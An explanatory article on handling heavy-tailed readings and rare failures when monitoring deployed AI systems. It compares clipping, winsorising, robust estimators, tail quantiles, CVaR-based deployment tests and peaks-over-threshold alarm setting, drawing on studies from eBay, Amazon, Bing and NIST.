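# Heavy-tailed inputs and rare failures in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

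## Heavy tails, rare failures and what a monitor records

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves while people use it for real work. The operator looks for signs of trouble in measurements such as how long each answer took, what it cost and how risky a classifier rated it. A few enormous values can dominate any average of these measurements, and the failures that matter most may occur only once in thousands or millions of uses. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses happens about ten times a day in a service with a million daily requests, but someone who reads a hundred random transcripts will almost certainly miss it. Statisticians and engineers have proposed different ways to treat the extreme values, and the choice may affect whether operators discover the rare failures.

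### From reading to alarm

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes the basic design of a monitor, which captures a running system's inputs and outputs, computes metrics from them and looks for deviations from expected behaviour. A *reading* is a number that the monitor records for one use of the system, such as a loss, a cost, a delay or a risk score. The *baseline* is a summary of normal behaviour, usually a centre and a spread, with which the monitor compares new readings. When readings differ from the baseline by more than some threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and a person checks the flagged uses to decide whether anything went wrong. Some versions are fully automated and omit this check, while manual versions have no alarm and rely on engineers' periodic checks or users' complaints.

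In practice, teams vary in what they record. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Teams in six of the seven sessions tracked summary statistics of their models' predictions, but operational readings such as response time came up in only three. One team expected about 5% of its predictions to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a fault. Broad monitoring also produced many false alarms, and one team had learned to wait until several signals moved together. In other cases, teams relied on colleagues elsewhere in the company to call when an output looked wrong. The sample is small and consists mostly of teams that run prediction models rather than chatbots, but it suggests how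 informal monitoring can be.

Nobody has settled how to monitor deployed AI systems well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report lists the lack of trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods and tools as a gap that affects every kind of monitoring. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and were unsure what to do with an anomaly after finding one. One attendee called the recording of uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The remark comes from notes, not a recording, but the report also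 lists uncertainty and variability among the barriers to good monitoring. Recording uncertainty matters a great deal for heavy-tailed readings, because a daily average reported alone can be far off without anyone noticing.

### Extreme readings, unusual inputs and rare failures

An *extreme reading* is a number far from most others of its kind. An *unusual input* is a request unlike those the system normally receives or learned from. A *failure* is a use in which the system does something its operator has defined as unacceptable. Failures are rare when their *base rate*, the share of all uses that are failures, is small. Any of the three can occur without the others, so an unusual input need not produce an extreme reading, and an extreme reading need not indicate a failure.

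Ordinary inputs can produce extreme readings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a short answer now and a very long one later. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an experiment that generated 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The longest tenth of the answers held 35.7% of the total length, and the 99th percentile was on average about 11 times the median. A rambling answer to a plain question is an extreme reading of length and cost, but it is a failure only if the operator has ruled long answers unacceptable. Coding agents vary in the same way. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that runs on the same task could differ by up to 30 times in the tokens (short pieces of text) they consumed, although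 the most expensive of four runs typically cost only about twice as much as the cheapest. One user's request can also delay another's. *Taming Request Imbalance* (2026) describes how a very long prompt at the head of a queue holds up the short ones behind it.

An input can be unusual even when nothing is wrong. For example, a tax chatbot might receive its first question in Welsh and answer it correctly, in the usual time and at the usual cost. Whole streams of data can change in a similar way. Leest and colleagues mention national holidays and sales campaigns, which shift the inputs for some groups of customers but not others. Their participants complained about monitors that flag changes with no effect on the system's predictions or actions.

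Failures can also affect ordinary inputs without obviously changing a monitor's readings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that, from 5 August 2025, sent some requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for very long inputs, which degraded the answers. It affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A separate compiler bug in the same weeks was more erratic, and the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Users reported the degradation, which the company's evaluations had not captured, and the postmortem mentions no extreme delay or cost that revealed the bugs. Although a fault in 0.8% of requests is common compared with the failures discussed here, Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August.

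### Means, quantiles and tails

The *mean* of a set of readings is their sum divided by their number. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is the usual measure of spread. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the readings fall. The median is the 50% quantile, and the 95th percentile is the 95% quantile. Operators can often learn things from quantiles that they can't learn from the mean. In one set-up in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026), the median time to the first word of output was 0.52 seconds, but the 95th percentile was 12.5 seconds, 24 times as long.

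An *outlier* is a reading that lies far from the rest. There is no universal cut-off, and the cause may be a broken sensor or a genuine event. Whether to expect outliers depends on the tail of the distribution. In a *heavy-tailed distribution*, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, so a few of them can make up most of a sum. Many heavy tails roughly follow a power law, in which the share of readings above x is proportional to x to the power of minus a, where a is the *tail exponent*. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

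Language-model services produce heavy tails in some readings but not all. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports prompts from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a heavy tail of very long ones. *ServeGen* (2025), a study of production traffic, also fits input lengths with heavy-tailed distributions, but finds that output lengths follow an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* found that an exponential distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for output lengths on only 10.7% of its prompts, against 93.1% for a heavy-tailed alternative. *ServeGen* examined mixed traffic, whereas the scheduling study examined repeated answers to the same prompt, and its 100 answers per prompt are better evidence about the bulk of a distribution than about its far tail. An operator would have to check each reading separately.

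The scheduling paper also proposes a mechanism for heavy-tailed answer lengths that has little to do with language as such. If an answer has a fixed chance p of stopping after each token, the chance that it runs past n tokens is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially with n. But p may vary between answers and sometimes be close to zero, as when the model has opened a long structured list and must finish it. If the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a−1), averaging over p turns the exponential decay into a power law, and the share of answers longer than n tokens falls as n^(−a). A mixture of processes with exponential tails can therefore have a heavy tail.

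### The Pareto case

The Pareto distribution is a pure power law above some smallest value m, and it lets one work out exactly how much the extremes weigh. The share of readings above x is (m/x)^a. When a is greater than 1, the share of the *total* that those readings carry is (m/x)^(a−1). For the top 1% of readings, set (m/x)^a equal to 0.01, which gives m/x = 0.01^(1/a), and substitute:

share of the total carried by the top 1% = 0.01^((a−1)/a)

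At a = 1.5 the exponent is one third and the share is 21.5%. At a = 1.2 it is one sixth and the share is 46.4%, so that one reading in a hundred accounts for nearly half of everything. The familiar 80/20 rule, under which a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the wealth, corresponds to a of about 1.16 by the formula in *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025). (Some authors quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which derives the same share formula, does so.)

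According to *Power-laws in economy and finance*, the largest of N values grows as N^(1/a) relative to a typical one. For example, a service that records 10,000 delays a day, each at least one second long, collects a million readings in a hundred days. The table gives the delay that one reading in a million exceeds, and the effect of a delay of that size on the average for the day it occurs.

| Tail exponent a | True mean (seconds) | Share of the top 1% | One-in-a-million delay (seconds) | Added to that day's average (seconds) |
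|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.6% | 100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 21.5% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 46.4% | 100,000 | 10 |

With a = 1.2, a single request raises the day's average from about 6 seconds to about 16, and an operator who watches only the average may look for a change in the system that never happened. Nobody would notice the effect with a = 3.

Two thresholds in a explain this. When a is 2 or less, a Pareto distribution has infinite variance. The variance of any actual sample is finite but tends to keep growing as data come in, so a baseline built on the standard deviation never stabilizes. The daily average still converges if a is above 1, but slowly. Halving its typical error takes four times as many readings when the variance is finite, eight times as many at a = 1.5, and 64 times as many at a = 1.2. When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too.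 Each day's average is still finite, but it does not converge as readings accumulate, and one day's figure is a poor guide to the next.

Real readings have ceilings, such as a time-out or a maximum answer length, so their true mean and variance are finite. But if the ceiling is thousands of times higher than the typical reading, the daily average will still jump about almost as much as the formula predicts. However, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that few real distributions follow a power law over their whole range, and that some which look like power laws are something else. One common alternative is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance are always finite.

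### Clipping, winsorising and trimming

Ten delays, in seconds, are enough to show the standard ways of taming an outlier:

1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 77

The mean is 10, although nine of the ten delays are 5 seconds or less. The median is 2.5.

*Clipping* replaces every reading beyond a fixed cap with the cap. With a cap of 10 seconds, the 77 becomes 10 and the mean falls to 3.3. *Winsorising* clips readings at percentiles of the sample. If the operator winsorises the top tenth, the 77 becomes 5, the largest remaining value, and the mean is 2.8. *Trimming* discards the most extreme readings instead of replacing them, which leaves nine delays with a mean of about 2.6.

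Clipping and winsorising look alike here, but they differ when all the delays grow. If every delay becomes ten times as long, clipping records all ten readings as 10, its fixed cap, so the clipped mean is 10. The winsorised mean rises to 28 because its cap moves with the data. A fixed cap therefore limits how far the average can rise, while a moving cap can rise so far that long delays count as normal.

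All of these are attempts at a *robust estimator*, one that a small share of extreme or corrupted readings cannot move far. The untreated list shows why an operator might want one. Its standard deviation is 22.4 seconds, so an alarm set at three standard deviations above the mean would go off at 77.1 seconds and miss the outlier, which is just below that. Statisticians call this *masking*, because outliers inflate the mean and standard deviation used to detect them.

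### Four answers

An operator with heavy-tailed readings can clip them, which makes the average steadier but introduces some bias. The operator can also measure the tail directly, for example with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst x% of cases. Some researchers extrapolate beyond the largest readings so far using *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave. Another approach, *importance sampling*, provokes rare failures by drawing from a distribution in which they are common, then reweights the results to match real use. Clipping, tail measures and extrapolation all start from readings, so they can help with failures only to the extent that those failures show up in the readings.

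## The case for clipping extreme readings

A good baseline stays steady while a system behaves normally and moves when its behaviour changes. The mean of heavy-tailed readings often does neither. One very long delay can add several seconds to a day's average, enough to hide a real shift of a second or two. Robust statisticians prefer a small, steady error to an average that is right in the long run but varies widely from day to day. Many people who run large online experiments agree, and much of the practical evidence comes from them.

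### How far one reading can move an average

Suppose a logging fault records the 4-second delay in the earlier list of ten (1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 77 seconds) in milliseconds, as 4,000. The mean jumps from 10 to about 410, while the median stays at 2.5. Statisticians measure this difference by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of corrupt readings that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. It is effectively zero for the mean, since one bad reading is enough, and 50% for the median. No higher value is possible, because if more than half the readings could be corrupt, nobody could tell which ones were genuine.

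Winsorising falls in between. Winsorising the top tenth can absorb one bad reading in ten but not two. After the logging fault, the list contains both 77 and 4,000, so the cap becomes 77 and the winsorised mean jumps from 2.8 to 17.3. With a fixed cap of 10 seconds, the clipped mean rises only from 3.3 to 3.9.

The *influence function* measures the effect of a single reading on an estimate. It is the change in the estimate when a tiny share of the readings takes the value x, divided by that share. For the mean, it equals x minus the mean, so it grows without limit as x moves away. With a fixed cap, the influence grows up to the cap and then stays constant. For the median, it depends only on which side of the median x falls. For a few estimators, such as Tukey's biweight, it shrinks back to zero for very distant readings, which effectively discards them.

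### Huber's estimator and median-of-means

Winsorising changes the readings and then averages them as usual. Peter Huber's estimator, from 1964, instead changes how much a distant reading counts. The ordinary mean is the value that minimizes the sum of squared distances to the readings, and the squaring is what gives distant readings their weight. Huber's loss for a distance r is quadratic only up to a limit δ:

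loss(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

The loss grows linearly beyond δ. One way to compute the estimate is to start with a guess such as the median, move any reading more than δ from the guess to exactly δ from it, average the results to get a new guess, and repeat until the guess settles. With δ = 3, the ten original delays give an estimate of 2.9 seconds. The 77 counts as 5.9, and would still count as 5.9 if it were 77,000.

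*Median-of-means* needs no cap. The operator splits the readings at random into k groups, takes the mean of each group and then takes the median of those means. For example, the ten delays might be split into the pairs (2, 1), (3, 77), (2, 5), (1, 4) and (3, 2). The pair means are 1.5, 40, 3.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and their median is 2.5. The 77 distorts only one of the five means. *ℓ1-regression with Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2018), which traces the idea to work by Nemirovski and Yudin in 1983, notes that the method has the advantage over truncation of requiring no prior knowledge of the distribution.

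### The guarantee

The theoretical case concerns unlucky days. Let σ be the standard deviation of the readings, n their number and d a small probability. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that, except with probability d, the sample mean misses the true mean by at most

σ/√n × √(1/d)

For some distributions with finite variance, the sample mean does almost this badly. If the readings followed a bell curve, the factor √(1/d) would shrink to √(2 log(1/d)), where log is the natural logarithm. At d = 0.001, the two factors are 31.6 and about 3.7. So in the worst case, an operator who will tolerate a larger error on only one day in a thousand must allow for errors more than eight times as large as a bell curve would produce.

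Median-of-means recovers the logarithm without the bell curve. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, survey this and other "sub-Gaussian" estimators, including the trimmed mean and an estimator due to Olivier Catoni. (*Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) is a recent addition to the same line of work.)

The proof for median-of-means is short. By Chebyshev's inequality, the mean of a group of n/k readings lies within 2σ√(k/n) of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the k group means can lie further away only if at least half of the groups do. The groups are independent and each misses with probability at most 1/4, so the chance that half of them miss is at most e^(−k/8). Setting k to 8 log(1/d) brings that chance down to d, and the error is then at most

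σ/√n × √(32 log(1/d))

At d = 0.001 this recipe calls for 56 groups and the factor is 14.9, about half the sample mean's 31.6. The constant of 32 is large because the proof is simple. Catoni's estimator gets close to a factor of 3.7 at the same d if the variance is known. The simple guarantee doesn't help at larger d, such as d = 0.05, where its factor is 9.8 and the sample mean's is 4.5.

Median-of-means handles rare huge readings better than widespread corruption. With a million readings in 56 groups, 28 corrupt readings could ruin the estimate if each fell in a different group. Its guarantee also assumes finite variance. Under a Pareto tail with a = 1.5, median-of-means still reduces the largest errors, but its error shrinks no faster than the ordinary mean's with more readings.

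### The price of a cap

Clipping introduces *bias*, an error in one direction that does not shrink as readings accumulate. For a Pareto variable with a = 1.5 and a smallest value of 1, the true mean is 3. With a cap of c, the mean of the clipped readings is 3 − 2/√c, a downward bias of 2/√c. The mean of their squares is 4√c − 3, and subtracting the square of their mean gives the variance. The typical error of the average of n clipped readings is the square root of bias² + variance/n.

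| Cap | Bias (downwards) | Standard deviation of a reading | Typical error, 100 readings | Typical error, 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 5.4 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 10.7 | 1.07 | 0.12 |
| None | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The right cap depends on how much data there is. Below about 70 readings, a cap of 10 beats a cap of 100. The best cap is 36 for 100 readings and about 740 for 10,000. Although its entries are infinite, the uncapped average would land fairly close to 3 on most days. The entries are infinite because the average is occasionally very far off, and a monitor would raise a false alarm on those days.

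The bias also matters less in monitoring than it appears from the table. When an operator compares today's clipped average with last month's, both have the same bias as long as the tail keeps its shape. If the tail grows heavier and a falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the true mean doubles from 3 to 6, while the mean with a cap of 100 rises only from 2.8 to 4.0. The clipped average badly understates the change, but the rise of 1.2 is still easy to detect because, with 10,000 readings a day, the clipped average normally varies by about 0.05. However, a change confined to readings already above the cap would not move the clipped average at all.

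### Tests at eBay

In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version of its product to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares the average outcomes. A monitor similarly compares new readings with a baseline, and heavy tails cause similar problems. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) explains that even services with enormous traffic can have too little data, because the outcomes they care about often have a very large standard deviation relative to their mean. Heavy tails can also distort significance tests. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used real data on how many videos the users of an online platform had published. With groups of 100 and 1,000 users, the test statistic did not follow the bell curve that the standard test assumes, which makes the rate of false positives differ from the intended one.

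*Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (Wang and Burke, 2019) describes how eBay dealt with the problem. The data covered two weeks of spending by ten million customers, most of whom bought nothing. Among those who bought something, 89% spent less than $200, while the top 1% spent $1,250 or more each and accounted for 28% of all spending. The fitted tail exponent was between 1 and 2, which implies infinite variance.

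They began with a thousand *A/A tests*, which compare two groups that receive the same treatment, so that any significant difference is a false positive. Even with two million customers in each group, the results varied so much that eBay could reliably detect only changes of 7.5% or more in average spending. Most of its product changes have smaller effects.

Winsorising steadied the results but produced too many false positives when each group had its own cap. Wang and Burke ran 500 A/A tests with half a million customers in each group and a significance threshold of 10%, which should give about 50 false positives. They got 79 when they capped each group at a high percentile of its own spending. Such percentiles are unstable in a heavy tail, and in one case the two caps were $1,069 and $947, which pushed the two averages apart. With a single cap taken from the combined data, the count fell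 to 46. Huber's estimator followed the same pattern in a separate set of 500 tests, giving 93 false positives when fitted to each group separately and 45 when fitted to both in a single regression.

Wang and Burke's warning also applies to monitors, although they were not writing about them. An operator who winsorises today's readings at today's 99th percentile and the baseline at its own 99th percentile makes the same mistake and can expect extra false alarms. The problem was less serious in tests with more than two million customers per group.

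In simulations with a known true effect, Wang and Burke report mean squared errors about a thousand times smaller with a single cap or Huber regression than with untreated means. The bias is less flattering. When the true effect was a 2.2% rise in spending, the winsorised estimate fell short by about 0.7 percentage points on average, roughly a third of the effect. Quadrupling the sample did not help. Huber regression fell short by about 0.3 points. (The paper labels these figures absolute deviations, but many are negative, so they appear to be signed averages.)

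The two sets of figures are inconsistent, because some of the reported mean squared errors are smaller than the square of the average error (the bias), which is impossible. If the reported errors leave out the bias, the winsorised estimate is still at least roughly 30 times better than the untreated one in every simulation once the bias is added back.

Huber's estimator had a clearer advantage in smaller samples. In a test on sales in about 10,000 merchandise categories, the smallest detectable change was about 28% with untreated means, 17% with winsorising and 0.9% with Huber regression. Adding pre-experiment data, such as each category's earlier sales, reduced it to about 0.1%.

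Some statisticians would model the tail instead of capping it. Lopes, Taddy and Gardner, in *Scalable Semiparametric Inference for the Means of Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, make few assumptions about the bulk of the data and fit a parametric model to the tail. Wang and Burke considered such a method and acknowledged its low error rate, but the amount of computation deterred the team because eBay runs many of these calculations every day.

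### 699 experiments at Amazon

Unlike the eBay simulations, real experiments have no known right answer, so it is hard to show that a capped estimate is closer to the truth. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, addressed this problem using 699 experiments on Amazon's supply chain, in which the units were products. They split each experiment in two, applied a candidate estimator to one part and compared the result with the uncapped difference of means in the other. That difference is noisy but right on average, so its noise adds the same amount to every candidate's expected squared error and does not change their ranking. A single experiment would provide little evidence, so they pooled the scores from all of them.

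The tails were heavy, though it is not entirely clear how heavy. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an average exponent of 2.32 for the probability density, which corresponds to a tail exponent a of about 1.3. But they used the Hill estimator, which normally yields a itself. If their reported exponents are values of a, most of the experiments would have had finite variance.

The plain difference of means ranked last. Median-of-means did a little better and winsorising did much better. The top-ranked method winsorised, adjusted for each product's results before the experiment, and gave less weight to products with high values on a related measure such as expected demand. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that heavy-tailed data need aggressive downweighting and truncation, though the winsorising altered only the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.

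Median-of-means did poorly for a method with such a good guarantee. One likely reason is that it was run with 1,000 groups, when 56 suffice for d = 0.001. Using more groups makes each one smaller. When readings have a long upper tail, the means of small groups are more skewed, so their median tends to fall below the true mean.

Better estimates did not clearly lead to better decisions. Tripuraneni and colleagues also estimated how much money Amazon would have made by acting on three of the estimators, none of them winsorised, and found no statistically significant difference. By contrast, lowering the threshold for adopting a change could have more than doubled the estimated gains. So although the Amazon study is good evidence that downweighting extremes improves accuracy, it does little to show that the improvement makes money.

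### When the value is in the extremes

Research on Microsoft's search engine Bing raises the worry that extreme results may be the ones worth finding. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments with an average of about 20 million users each. Most changes to Bing did almost nothing, and a few had large effects. The estimated tail exponent of the true effects was between 0.84 and 1.32 for four short-run measures of search quality, and about 4 for two long-run measures.

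*A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) argues that the best way to test ideas depends on whether the tail exponent is below or above 3. Below 3, most of the value comes from a few outliers so large that a small, noisy test can find them, so a company should test as many ideas as it can. Above 3, a small test rarely changes anyone's mind, and a few large tests are better.

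A typical idea has a tiny effect, so a modestly positive test result is probably luck. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) advise shrinking such results strongly towards zero, but hardly shrinking huge ones, which are much more likely to be real. Capping the results would do the opposite, because it would reduce the large ones and leave the modest ones unchanged.

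Defenders of clipping can reply that Azevedo and colleagues study how effects vary across experiments, with one number per experiment, whereas eBay and Amazon cap the readings of single customers or products within an experiment. Effects can be heavy-tailed even when individual readings are not. Bing's main measure was the share of a user's searches that succeed, which cannot exceed 100%, so no user's reading could be extreme, yet the effects were heavy-tailed. By steadying the average within each experiment, clipping should make a large true effect easier to spot.

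Azevedo and colleagues removed experiments that showed signs of technical faults, because a few flukes among ordinary effects can look like a heavy tail. An untreated average can also give a biased answer to the question a company is asking. Wang, Gupta and colleagues show in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that heavy users can bias the results of short experiments, and they propose a correction based on resampling.

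The reply is weaker when an effect changes the average through only a few readings. Wang and Burke found that the best cap rises with the size of the effect, because a larger effect often pushes more customers into the tail, where the cap removes real information. If a change to eBay made a few very large buyers spend twice as much, a capped average might not move. Similarly, a capped average in monitoring might miss a fault that makes a few very long delays even longer. A defender of clipping would have to accept this limitation and keep the raw readings for a separate check.

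### When the formula picks the cap

Official statisticians also use caps, and they have found that an automatic rule for choosing one can work badly. In a business survey, one firm with unusual sales and a large sampling weight can dominate an estimated total. Robert Clark proposed a method in a 1995 thesis that uses robust regression to set cut-offs that minimize the mean squared error. *A cautionary note on Clark Winsorization*, in the journal *Survey Methodology*, shows that the method's behaviour depends heavily on how many of these influential values the sample contains. The method trims harmless values when there are none, and it can become very conservative when there is one, depending on how far that value lies from the rest. It leaves ordinary values alone when there are two or more, but masking becomes a risk.

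A defender of clipping can accept all of this, since the trouble comes from letting the sample set its own cap. *A cautionary note on Clark Winsorization* recommends adding up the small changes to see whether they shift the total much. It still considers the method appealing if they do not, and otherwise suggests M-estimation, which includes Huber's estimator, because it gives the user more control.

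A monitor's operator has an easier task than a survey statistician without historical data, because the operator can set the cap from earlier readings and apply it to both the baseline and the new data. It would also make sense to record how many readings the cap changes and how much of the total it removes. In the Pareto example, a cap of 100 changes one reading in a thousand and removes about 7% of the total. A jump in either figure would be a reason to look at the raw readings.

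## The case for measuring the tail directly

A steady average helps an operator notice that a whole system has become slower or more expensive, but people responsible for safety usually worry about rare, serious failures. If 9,990 of an agent's 10,000 runs go well and ten delete a customer's files, those ten are the reason for having a monitor, and the average mostly describes the others. On this view, operators can keep the average, clipped if necessary, but they also need separate statistics for the worst cases.

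A clipped average can stay the same even when the longest delays get much worse. The Pareto delays from the previous section have a tail exponent of 1.5 and a smallest value of one second. If a fault makes every delay above 100 seconds ten times as long, the average with delays capped at 100 seconds does not change, while the average of the worst 1% rises from about 65 seconds to about 335.

### High quantiles

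The simplest tail statistic is a high quantile, such as the 99th percentile, which is 21.5 seconds in the Pareto example. With 10,000 readings a day, about 100 lie above it, and its typical error is about 7%. The 99.9th percentile is 100 seconds, but only ten readings lie above it, so its typical error is 21%. That is precise enough for many purposes. If the tail exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the 99th percentile more than doubles, to 46.4 seconds.

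However, a quantile does not depend on how far above it the larger readings lie, so it can miss changes in them, much as a cap does. The fault that lengthens delays above 100 seconds does not change the 99th percentile.

Computing an exact quantile means storing and sorting every reading, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a service with millions of requests a day. Operators can instead use a *sketch*, a small summary that they update with each new reading. Some sketches limit only the error in the answer's position in the sorted list. If the position may be off by 1% of the list, an estimate of the 99.5th percentile can be anything from the 98.5th percentile to the maximum, a range too wide to be useful when the tail is heavy.

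Another kind of sketch guarantees the accuracy of the value instead. It divides the range of possible readings into buckets, each about 2% wider than the one below, and counts the readings in each. To find the 99th percentile, it adds up the counts from the top until it reaches 1% of the total, then reports a value from the middle of the bucket where it stopped. The answer is within 1% of the sample quantile, however heavy the tail. About 914 buckets cover everything from a millisecond to a day. Two servers can also combine their sketches by adding the counts, whereas averaging their 99th percentiles generally gives the wrong answer.

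A monitor can also fix a boundary in advance and measure the share of readings beyond it. Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, tested a version of this idea on seven public datasets, including network traffic and medical images. The method models normal data as a set of clusters and reports the share of recent points that lie outside all of them. When 2% of the points in a window were anomalies, this share ranked a contaminated window above a clean one 86% of the time on average. Methods that compared whole samples without such a model reached at most 73%, because ten anomalies in a window of 500 points barely change the sample as a whole.

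The result supports counting less than it first appears to, because Asadi also averaged the same model's scores over each window, and that average did just as well at 2%. So most of the gain came from scoring each point against a model of normal behaviour. Counting was more robust in one test with 64 measurements per point, where the average score did little better than chance. But the count could not detect a change in the mix of normal clusters, since no single point was abnormal. An operator who measures only the tail would miss such changes.

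### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of how bad the worst cases are. For a loss L and a level p, such as 0.99, it is

CVaR = minimum over c of: c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − p)

E stands for the average over all cases. The formula gives the average of the worst 1% because it takes the minimum over c. Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by that amount times the share of losses above c, divided by 1 − p. The two changes cancel when that share is exactly 1 − p, which makes c the p-quantile. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst cases exceed c, and adding c gives their average loss.

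For example, with p = 0.8, the worst fifth of the earlier delays of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 77 seconds consists of 5 and 77, whose average is 41. At c = 5, only the 77 exceeds c, by 72, so the average excess over all ten readings is 7.2 and the formula also gives 5 + 7.2/0.2 = 41. It gives 43.5 at c = 10 and 41.5 at c = 3, both higher. The operator doesn't need to estimate the quantile separately, and the formula still works when many losses are tied.

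Estimating CVaR takes a lot of data. At p = 0.99, only the 20 worst cases in a sample of 2,000 determine the estimate, and those cases vary the most. In a day of 10,000 Pareto-distributed delays, one delay of 10,000 seconds raises the mean by one second and the 99% CVaR by 100 seconds. When the tail exponent is 2 or less, the CVaR estimate has infinite variance, as does the sample mean.

Defenders of clipping can therefore object that CVaR brings back the noise that clipping is meant to reduce. The plain average equals 0.99 times the average of the ordinary cases plus 0.01 times the CVaR, and nearly all of its noise comes from the CVaR. Reporting the two parts separately doesn't make the tail easier to measure, but it lets the operator see whether a change came from the tail or from ordinary use, and it keeps the figure for ordinary use steady.

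### CVaR as a condition for deployment

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure, READY, for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, and CVaR can be one of its conditions. READY evaluates the agent together with the people who check its work. An organization first defines success for a particular job, such as auditing patient records. It then uses one set of cases to choose a rule for when to send the agent's work to a human reviewer, picking the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target. Finally, it tests that rule, unchanged, on cases it has held back.

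A reliability target treats all failures alike. If some failures are much worse than others, the organization can also assign each case a loss, such as the severity of a mistaken action or the cost of recovering from it, and set a limit on the CVaR of those losses.

READY requires an upper confidence bound on the CVaR, not just the point estimate, to be below the limit. The reference method for finding this bound is the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly samples the held-back cases with replacement and recalculates the CVaR each time. The bound is a high percentile of the results. The bootstrap samples runs of the same task, or cases from the same patient, as a group because they are not independent.

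The organization must fix the loss function, the tail level, the limit and the confidence level before it looks at the held-back results. Otherwise it could adjust them until the agent passed. READY also reports how many cases effectively determined the tail estimate. If there are too few for a precise bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the organization may not relax the limit to get a pass. Chatrath and colleagues held back 375 cases in their patient-records example, so a 99% CVaR would have depended on about four of them.

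The bootstrap cannot produce a loss larger than the largest one in the sample, and this verdict does not fully fix that weakness. Suppose one case in 5,000 causes a loss of 1,000 units and no other case causes a loss of more than one. The true 99% CVaR is at least 20. But about two thirds of samples of 2,000 cases contain none of the large losses, and in those samples the upper bound is at most one. The count of tail cases would still be 20 and the bound would look precise, so an organization with a limit of five would approve the agent.

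READY is a pre-deployment test, and Chatrath and colleagues leave continuous monitoring outside its scope. An operator could still apply the same calculation and limit to each month's readings, and report insufficient evidence when that is the result.

### Peaks over threshold

A fitted tail model can reach levels that too few readings exceed for a direct estimate. The *peaks over threshold* method uses only the readings above a high threshold t and models their *excesses*, the amounts by which they exceed it. Guggilam, Zaidi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Anomaly Detection Using Extreme Value Theory*, trace the method to a 1975 result by Pickands. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approach a *generalized Pareto distribution* as t rises. The share of excesses larger than y is then

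(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/β) when ξ = 0

The *scale* β sets the typical size of an excess, and the *shape* ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. A positive shape gives a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ, so a Pareto tail with a = 1.5 has a shape of two thirds. A shape of zero gives an exponential tail. A negative shape gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum, as it might for a risk score that cannot exceed 1.

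The operator chooses a target probability q, such as one reading in 10,000, and wants the alarm threshold T that normal readings exceed with that probability. If k of n readings lie above t, the chance that a reading exceeds T is k/n times the chance that an excess is larger than T − t. Setting this equal to q and solving for T gives

T = t + (β/ξ) × [(k/(nq))^ξ − 1], or t + β × log(k/(nq)) when ξ = 0

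Suppose 200 of 10,000 readings exceed t = 10, the scale is 1 and q is 0.0001. Then k/(nq) is 200. With a shape of zero, the threshold is 10 + log(200), or about 15.3. With a shape of 0.3, it is 10 + (200^0.3 − 1)/0.3, or about 23.0.

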